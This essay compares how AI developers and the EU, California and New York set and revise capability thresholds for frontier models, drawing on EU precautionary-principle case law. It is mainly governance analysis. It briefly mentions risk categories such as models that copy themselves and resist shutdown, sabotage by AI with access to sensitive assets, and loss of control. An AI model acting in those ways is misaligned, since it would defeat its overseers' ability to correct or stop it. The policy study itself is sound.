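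Officials who have no stated level must find another standard. In 1994 a Dutch advisory committee assessing oilseed rape modified to resist herbicide asked whether genes spreading from the crop would have a persistently negative effect on the environment, using the natural situation as its reference point. Committees later reasoned that genes for herbicide resistance were already widespread in nature, so their spread from crops was acceptable. Others could have compared the crop with conventional or sustainable farming. Von Schomberg traces conflicts between European scientific bodies to this choice of standard and says they had little to do with the probability of major environmental damage.

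AI developers make a similar choice when they pick the baseline for a new model. Von Schomberg thinks open standards are good for a democracy because they invite citizens to argue about them. That is reasonable when citizens can vote out the people who apply the standard, but when a company applies it, the openness mainly benefits the company.

### Pfizer and the antibiotics ban

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to promote growth. Doctors also used these antibiotics, or closely related ones, to treat people. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to humans, although nobody had proved that this happened. Pfizer, the only producer of the banned antibiotic virginiamycin, and Alpharma, which made another, bacitracin zinc, each asked the EU's Court of First Instance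 to annul the ban.

Some strong evidence supported Pfizer. Denmark had banned virginiamycin first, relying on a report from its veterinary laboratory. According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the report itself found no acute threat, since Danish doctors were not yet using that class of antibiotics. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded in July 1998 that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. A few days later Denmark submitted a new study on live rats, which the committee dismissed as adding nothing new.

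The court upheld both bans on 11 September 2002. According to its press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), an authority need not wait until a risk's reality and seriousness are fully apparent. But it may not act on "mere conjecture" or aim at zero risk, and before acting it needs as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows.

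The Council was free to disagree with its scientists, but the court ruled that an authority that rejects a committee's opinion must explain why. Segnana quotes the requirement that the authority's reasons be "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The court thought the Council had met this requirement, partly because it had drawn on the committee's own analysis.

The judges examined the Council's conclusion much less closely. In the parallel Court of First Instance judgment, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), they checked only for a manifest error, a misuse of powers, or a clear excess of discretion. They would not choose between competing scientific views, and they left the institutions to decide how much risk was too much. Because this discretion was so broad, they considered procedural guarantees all the more important, especially the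 duty to examine the evidence carefully and impartially.

The Court of First Instance also held that courts may check whether an EU institution has followed its own published guidelines. An institution that publishes criteria for precaution therefore takes a legal risk if it ignores them, much as the Financial Stability Oversight Council did when it departed from its own guidance in the MetLife case.

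These rules prevent an authority from banning a product on a hunch or dismissing a scientific opinion without a scientific answer. The affected company can detect a breach by comparing the committee's opinion with the reasons for the ban, and the court can annul the measure. The rules do fairly well on all three questions from the previous section.

The court held that authorities may do without a proper committee opinion only in exceptional circumstances, but it found such circumstances in both cases. The committee had given no proper opinion on the rat study, and nobody had asked it about bacitracin zinc. The judges accepted that the institutions already knew enough from other reports and from research on similar antibiotics. Segnana approves of combining strict procedure with lenient review of substance, on the ground that politicians should decide which risks society accepts. I think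 leniency about procedure is harder to defend on that ground, because the procedure was supposed to make up for the lenient review.

### Fifteen European cases

Garnett and Parsons examined whether EU institutions followed the guidelines. They searched the EU's legal database for the phrase "precautionary principle" and found 40 directives, 32 regulations, 41 decisions and 109 court judgments. They picked 15 cases from these: four directives, four regulations, three regulatory decisions and four judgments. They rated each as weak, moderate or strong according to the severity of the possible harm, the evidence required, and the action taken, including any provision for review.

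Of the eight pieces of legislation, three came out as strong, three as moderate and two as weak. The directive on releasing genetically modified organisms was strong because it requires field tests before anyone may sell such a product. The directive on offshore oil and gas was weak because operators need not reduce a risk further once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Five of the seven decisions and judgments were also weak. The main exception was the 1996 ban on exporting British beef during the BSE ("mad cow") crisis, which the court upheld without definitive evidence that the disease had spread to people.

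Garnett and Parsons conclude that legislators did not follow the guidelines consistently, while the courts did better by insisting on plausible evidence of a hazard. Institutions rarely fully compared costs and benefits. Some laws required a review when new evidence appeared, but none of the cases included guidance on what evidence would justify a review or who had to produce it.

The study shows how the principle worked in particular cases, but not how often institutions ignored the guidelines. Its cases were chosen for their interest, and it considered only judgments in disputes between member states and the EU, which left out *Pfizer*. Two of the cases, the beef judgment of 1998 and a decision on creosote from 1999, predate the guidelines. Some of the variation may also be sensible, since worse possible harm can justify asking for less evidence. Syngenta, a pesticide maker with an interest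 in how Europe applies the principle, funded the research.

### What an AI company lacks

The Commission wrote its criteria for public authorities, which have scientific committees to advise them and courts to review their decisions. A developer that applies the same criteria to its own thresholds has neither by default.

An AI company also lacks political authority. In *Pfizer*, the court let the Council overrule a scientific committee because politicians answer for their choices, while the committee's members have "neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities" (quoted in Segnana). The same is true of a chief executive. When OpenAI decides what counts as severe harm, it chooses a level of protection for people who didn't appoint it and can't remove it.

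The scientific committee in *Pfizer* worked for neither Pfizer nor the farmers, and the public could read its opinion, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of insiders. A company can hire outside evaluators, but it usually decides what they may test and for how long. Denmark could run its own experiments on virginiamycin because the drug was on the market, but an outside laboratory can repeat a test on an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access.

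Under a safety framework, the developer also determines whether its own model has reached a threshold. In the antibiotics case, Pfizer made virginiamycin, but the Council decided whether farmers could use it. Requiring companies to produce the evidence, as Europe does for medicines, works because someone other than the company judges it.

The Commission mainly wanted to stop governments from using precaution as a pretext for needless bans. AI developers, by contrast, are more likely to add too few safeguards than too many, so criteria that restrain excessive caution could give them further arguments for doing less. A developer could call an expensive safeguard disproportionate, or say that strengthening its filters would be inconsistent with what it did for earlier models.

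Companies are in some ways better placed than governments to take precautions. A developer can delay its own model immediately, without passing a law or defending the delay in court, and it knows more about the model than any regulator does.

For less willing developers, the duty to answer scientific advice is probably the most useful part of *Pfizer* to borrow. An outside group would publish its opinion on whether a model had reached a threshold, and a developer that disagreed would have to publish reasons of at least the same scientific quality before releasing the model. Anyone could see whether the developer had replied. This duty would still need a regulator or court that could stop the release if the developer did not reply adequately.

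## How AI developers set and change their thresholds

Requiring developers to answer outside reviewers before a release would be a stronger check than any that Anthropic or OpenAI has accepted. Anthropic has promised to send some of its risk reports to outside reviewers, who can publish their criticism, but it has not promised to reply to the reviewers or to delay a release until they finish. OpenAI says only that it "may solicit" input from outside experts.

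### The rules in force in late 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now in version 3.4, contains four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage, and one concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic compares its models with these thresholds in Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. It also promises an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

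OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI lists some other dangers, such as models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, for further research.

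Much of the framework that OpenAI began rewriting in August 2026 dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The 2025 version still appears to be in force. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and rated it "Critical" under its safety framework, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

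In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework as what it calls "the foundation" of its approach. The newer document covers any incident with more than 50 deaths, while the older one starts at thousands, yet their biological thresholds are almost word for word the same. If OpenAI had based its threshold on the amount of harm it wanted to prevent, a much lower minimum number of deaths should have led to a lower threshold, or at least to an explanation of why it didn't.

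METR compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It looks for the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, as described in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* |
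|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) and Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
| A biological threshold | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophe | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | The model gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift" that adds expected harm at severe scale |
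| Who decides about a model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The company |
| Who may amend the document | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them in consultation with the trust | Seven listed officers or groups may propose changes to the governance framework, and the legal team oversees the process | The company |
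| Notice and reasons | The new text and a list of changes, no later than the day they take effect | Material changes to the governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days of the update | An intention to update the document periodically |
| Outside checks | Reviewers for some risk reports, and a roughly yearly check on whether the company followed its procedures | Outside experts, if the company wants them | An intention to set up external oversight |

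Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to announce a change before it takes effect. Anthropic could publish a looser threshold and release a model under it on the same day. OpenAI could loosen a tier in its governance framework and explain the change a month later. The companies' rules do forbid silent changes, and an outsider can catch a breach by comparing versions. But the rules don't limit how far a company may move a threshold or how soon before a release it may do so.

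All three biological thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe", and each company decides what its own words mean. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, relies more on numbers. Outsiders can compare a score with its published cut-off, but xAI describes the contents of its policy as thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize", so it could ignore the number without violating the policy. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. But a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, so Meta could argue that a model falls short because another tool would have helped the attacker just as much.

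OpenAI also uses numbers, but mainly to clear models. Before running its pre-release tests, it decides what scores would suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule this out, but after a high score OpenAI also considers expert opinion, attempts to break the model's safeguards and the quality of the tests before reaching a "holistic judgment". This is the reverse of a one-sided rule, under which a high score would always trigger the safeguard. However, OpenAI says it treats one round of testing as showing the least a model can do, and it has been cautious in unclear cases such as GPT-5.

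### Which bodies can block a decision

Anthropic's experts write a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards they inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Because both learn of the decision only once it is final, neither can normally block it under the policy.

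The one exception concerns an argument Anthropic may make, that its model adds little risk because other companies' models already pose the same danger. If that argument plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the trust must both approve the report. But the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, presumably including whether the argument played a major role.

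This officer has an unusual amount of influence, because the same employee proposes changes to the thresholds, interprets them and approves releases under them. The Board can block a change to the text, but the trust cannot, because Anthropic only has to consult it. If the trustees thought a threshold was too high, they would have to persuade the chief executive and the officer to propose a lower one. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and when a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a Board member.

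Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing reviewers. Unless the trust demands a review, Anthropic must hold one only if the report omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge its conclusions and covers a model that Anthropic itself has found to be over its threshold for automated AI research. The requirement therefore depends partly on the company's own finding.

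A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as reached if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if more computation and better algorithms together normally make training nine times more effective each year, a doubled pace would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective in a year.

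In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is reached only if AI speeds progress up, not if it merely keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose training would have become three times more effective this year without AI tools, but becomes nine times more effective with them, the same gain as last year. AI has then doubled the pace, because a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in the time of one, but the threshold has not been reached. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect acceleration, which is its concern. That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means a company could depend heavily on AI for its research without having to call in a reviewer.

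OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a similar measure with a higher limit. Models would have to improve by a generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. A superhuman research agent would also meet the threshold, even if the speed-up had not yet happened. If the pace of AI progress only doubled, Anthropic might have to act while progress was still far below OpenAI's limit for speed.

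Outside review at Anthropic would usually come after the decision. The company sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the Board and the trust, and asks them to publish comments within 30 days. If the Board received a report on 1 March, the reviewers might get it on 8 March and publish on 7 April, when customers could already have been using the model for five weeks. Anthropic says it will try to have reviewers finish before the Board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this. About once a year, it also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that the required two people had signed a report, but would not be asked to assess their decision.

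OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power over releases. It consists of leaders from different parts of the company, and it approves the threat scenarios behind the thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation on whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The legal team must present material changes to the governance framework to the committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring its prior approval. The board can dismiss the chief executive, so it could presumably stop a release anyway, but only if it learned of the problem in time and was willing to step in.

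These bodies also depend on the staff who test the models. At OpenAI, the Head of Preparedness is one of the people who can propose changes to the company's governance framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

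In December 2025 the organisation SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each score, SaferAI gave the relevant quotations, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

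Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. This is much higher than any company's actual score because different companies do well on different criteria.

The frameworks did poorly on setting thresholds. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For risk analysis and evaluation as a whole, the median score was 17%, and the best existing practices combined scored only 39%.

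The median governance score was 20%, but a company that combined the best existing practices would score 75%. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, while Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. SaferAI suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. This is probably the study's most useful finding, because it separates what companies don't know how to do from what they haven't chosen to do.

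METR's comparison gives a more favorable picture because it counts a provision as present even if the provision only expresses an intention. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all twelve policies include some provision for accountability and for updates, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. SaferAI notes that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say.

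SaferAI's scores have limits too. They measure what companies have written, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one with a vague document. The scoring also involves judgement. The criteria follow a framework that Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had earlier proposed with colleagues, so SaferAI is applying a standard it helped to write. Unlike the companies, it has published its reasons for every score, so anyone who disagrees can look up the quotation and dispute the score.

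Some of the scores are already out of date. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces the old commitment to pause back to the first version. The current policy replaces it with narrower commitments to delay, some of which depend on what competitors do. But it also provides for outside reviews and gives the trust more power. Under SaferAI's criteria, the new policy would probably score higher on governance and might score lower on reducing risk.

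OpenAI's governance framework also appeared after the study. SaferAI had complained that some commitments became weaker over time, and that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not tell whether a change was a retreat or a sensible correction. OpenAI's promises to publish reasons for material changes and to reassess the document at least once a year partly answer this complaint. But they cover the governance framework, not the other document, which OpenAI is now rewriting.

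### Why developers want discretion

Developers mainly argue that the science is too immature for fixed rules. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has reached a threshold, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the Board to approve them in advance. It also used to require a full assessment every three months, but found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. Microsoft similarly says in its framework that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing.

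According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September 2026. Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI said it was hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. If this is right, a low score against criteria from those industries may partly reflect how new the field is.

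Developers also want room to respond to unforeseen risks, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping fixed tests. That reason would be more convincing if companies looked harder for such risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. Google DeepMind's method begins with foreseeable paths to harm, and OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only once it can measure the relevant capability. Both are reasonable ways to write thresholds, but they would do little to uncover new dangers.

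Critics also object to developers exercising this discretion themselves. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the company's 2025 framework, calls the standard for High safeguards "super vague" and says the security rules lack accountability. OpenAI wrote the standard and also decides what it requires, and the company profits if it requires little. The vagueness might be tolerable if an independent body decided what the standard required in each case, as courts do with vague laws.

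Immature science is a good reason to word a threshold loosely, but not to let the developer decide what the words mean. A company could keep the vague wording in its framework and still let an outsider decide whether a model fits the description. Anthropic largely accepts this argument, and observes that one organisation's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It favours governance by third parties in the long run, but for now it judges its own models.

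Anthropic is waiting partly because, it says, there are no well-established organisations or procedures for outside review. It treats its own arrangements as an experiment. Reviewers who meet its requirements are hard to find. They must know a great deal about testing dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can mislead, but a reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Most people with the right experience gained it by working at or for an AI developer. An outsider might also make mistakes that an insider would avoid, especially about how hard the company tried to bring out a model's abilities.

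These difficulties explain why Anthropic doesn't hand over every determination at once, but not why it can release a model before the reviewers have finished. They are even less of an excuse for other companies' lack of audits and risk officers, which banks and airlines have had for decades. A company also doesn't need better science to announce a new threshold a month before using it.

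## How law sets and changes thresholds for AI models

A state can set a capability threshold itself, or let companies set one and regulate the procedure. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable general models) takes the second approach. Large developers choose the level of each threshold and have a month after a change to publish and justify it, but the law doesn't require them to give notice beforehand. The EU does both. Its law uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to determine which models get extra scrutiny, while companies decide which abilities call for stronger safeguards.

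### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanation of its reasons, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

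This standard is relative, so the most advanced model in the world would have high-impact capabilities even if it couldn't help anyone make a weapon. A model that gives novices real help today could no longer meet the definition in a few years because newer models had overtaken it, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. OpenAI's biological threshold uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so it doesn't change as other models improve.

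Comparing a model with its rivals takes a lot of testing, so the Act uses its compute threshold as a shortcut and presumes that any model above it has high-impact capabilities. A common approximation for training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens would use about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. With 5 trillion tokens it would use 9 × 10²⁴ and stay just under. Fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data also count, so the second model could still cross the threshold before release.

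The Commission doesn't have to show anything about what a model above the threshold can do. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the provider argue at the same time that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can reject the argument as insufficiently substantiated. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's reply.

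The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 allow a provider to contest the classification on the basis of the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company that used its computation inefficiently and produced a mediocre model would have a good case. Excellent misuse filters on a strong model presumably would not be grounds for a challenge, since they leave the model's underlying abilities in place.

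### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation. It may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training, or proxies such as cost and energy use
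- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

To designate a model, the Commission must assess it as a whole and show that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Act doesn't weight the criteria, so two careful officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The criteria also don't fully solve the problem of a small model trained heavily on virology. The Commission could consider its biological abilities, but might struggle to show that such a narrow model was equivalent to the most advanced general ones, or that it was a general-purpose model.

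A provider whose model has been designated can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. The Commission must consider the request but need not carry out the reassessment. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

Article 52 gives no matching right to someone who thinks the Commission wrongly failed to designate a model. The law behind the MetLife case had the same gap. In Europe, the scientific panel partly fills this gap, because experts who don't work for the provider can issue an alert. But the alert doesn't oblige the Commission to designate the model.

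The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders can see whether a model is on the list, but they usually have to estimate how much computation it used. By contrast, the Commission has been able to evaluate models since 2 August 2026. It can also restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some of which concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

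### Changing the EU's number

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, given developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. These developments could justify moving the threshold in either direction.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. Abilities that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take a quarter of that in 2026, so a threshold meant to catch them should fall to 2.5 × 10²⁴. But cheaper hardware also lets the leading companies train with far more computation, so a threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models should rise, perhaps to 10²⁶. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold, though concern about what attackers can do favours lowering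 it.

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Article 51 doesn't list reducing the burden on firms as a ground for amendment, though a government could easily present it as an argument about the state of the art. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

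The Commission has been slow to update the compute threshold. In February 2026 its priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. The consolidated law of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

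A duty to act "when necessary" is hard to enforce. In 2015, Sweden won a case in the EU's General Court, which ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The statute in that case had set a deadline of 13 December 2013. Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets no deadline, so a government that sued over the compute threshold would first have to prove that an update had become necessary.

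If the Commission does change the number, it must use a delegated act, a measure by which it amends certain parts of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The European Commission's *Article 97* sets the limits on this power:

- The Commission must consult experts named by each member state before it adopts the act.
- The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the governments, can block the act within three months. Either can extend that period by another three.
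- Either can also take the power away from the Commission at any time, although acts already in force remain valid.
- The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews itself unless one of them objects.

If the Commission raised the threshold on 1 March, the change could take effect at the beginning of June, or in September if the Parliament or the Council wanted more time. It could take effect sooner only if both said they would not object. The Commission therefore can't raise the threshold on its own just before a model is released, whereas Anthropic's rules allow the company to do this with its own thresholds.

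The Article 97 procedure is good at preventing sudden changes to a threshold but does much less to prevent bad ones, because the Commission doesn't have to prove that the new number is better. Parliament and the Council can reject the change for any reason, and they don't need a reason to accept it. General EU law still requires the Commission to give reasons, and a court could annul the change for a manifest error under the lenient test from *Pfizer*.

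### The tiers companies write for themselves

The AI Act doesn't specify what level of biological or cyber ability is dangerous, so a provider above the compute threshold has to decide for itself. Providers can use the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, for guidance. The code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its legal duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign any of the code.

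The Code calls its thresholds "systemic risk tiers". Companies must define them for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. For any other systemic risk they identify, they may use different criteria if tiers would be unsuitable. Each set of tiers must be measurable, refer to model capabilities, and include at least one tier the model has not yet reached.

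The last requirement prevents a company from running out of thresholds. Astra already meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so OpenAI would have to define a higher one if it used its existing thresholds for the Code. Otherwise, its next cyber model could be far more dangerous than Astra without reaching a new threshold.

A company must also explain how it will use its tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and why that method keeps the risk acceptable, and it must add a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced it.

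These requirements are stricter than most companies' own policies. A company can't just list "biological risk" as something it takes seriously, or use a tier too vague to test. But the Code doesn't specify how high a tier should be, only that it should be "appropriate". A phrase like OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" might count as measurable if OpenAI explained which tests it used. The Commission can dispute how high a company sets a tier, but it has no official level to compare it with.

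The Code also requires a company to adopt its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The company must assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company isn't following it. A serious incident or a weakening safeguard can be such a reason. The company must check whether the framework still suits the models it plans for the next year, and record any breaches and their causes.

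Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of how and why the text changed. The Commission gets an unredacted copy within five business days, but companies need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code also asks for clear responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the work is sound. Separating these roles makes it less likely that the person who wants to release a model is the only one checking whether it has reached a tier. But the Code doesn't give an outsider the job of setting the tiers.

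### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies almost entirely on thresholds that companies set themselves. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

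California's SB 53 requires the company to review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's promise to explain material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework adds nothing to this requirement. SB 53 doesn't set a standard for the justification, so it might be enough for a company to say that its earlier threshold was too cautious.

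A company breaks the law if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, makes certain materially false or misleading statements about its risks, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

The most valuable part of SB 53 is the duty to comply, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal one. But the duty also gives companies a reason to promise less and to keep their wording vague. A developer that commits to adding filters whenever a model scores above 60% on a test can break the law by missing a filter, while one that writes that it "may utilize" thresholds, as xAI does, has promised very little that the Attorney General could enforce.

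California also requires regular reviews of its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The review doesn't have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The department can only advise, so changing the 10²⁶-operation threshold would take a new statute. That is slower than a delegated act, but it gives officials less room to change the threshold on their own.

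New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of its RAISE Act in 2025, which would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

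| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the capability threshold | The company, subject to the Commission's scrutiny | The company | The company |
| Regular review of the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| After a material change | Reasons and the full text to the Commission within five business days | Reasons and the new text to the public within 30 days | Reasons and the new text to the public within 30 days |
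| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could find breaches that the public would never see, such as a skipped test or a safeguard switched on a week late. But if the auditor can only check whether the company followed its own framework, it would still have to pass a company that set a very high threshold and kept to it. To object, the auditor would need the authority to question the threshold itself and a standard to judge it by.

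### One release under both kinds of law

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer's framework requires strict misuse filters once a model gives novices "meaningful" help with a biological weapon. Shortly before release, the developer changes "meaningful" to "decisive", concludes that the model's help is not decisive, and releases the model without the filters.

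In Europe, the developer couldn't treat the model as an ordinary one because of the computation it used. The developer would have to send the Commission the new wording and the reasons for it within days. The Commission could test the model and, if it decided that the change had left an unacceptable risk, demand filters or restrict access. In California, the developer could publish the change up to 30 days later. The Attorney General could object if the justification was misleading or if the developer released the model before the change took effect, but couldn't win by arguing that "decisive" was too high a threshold, because SB 53 sets no minimum.

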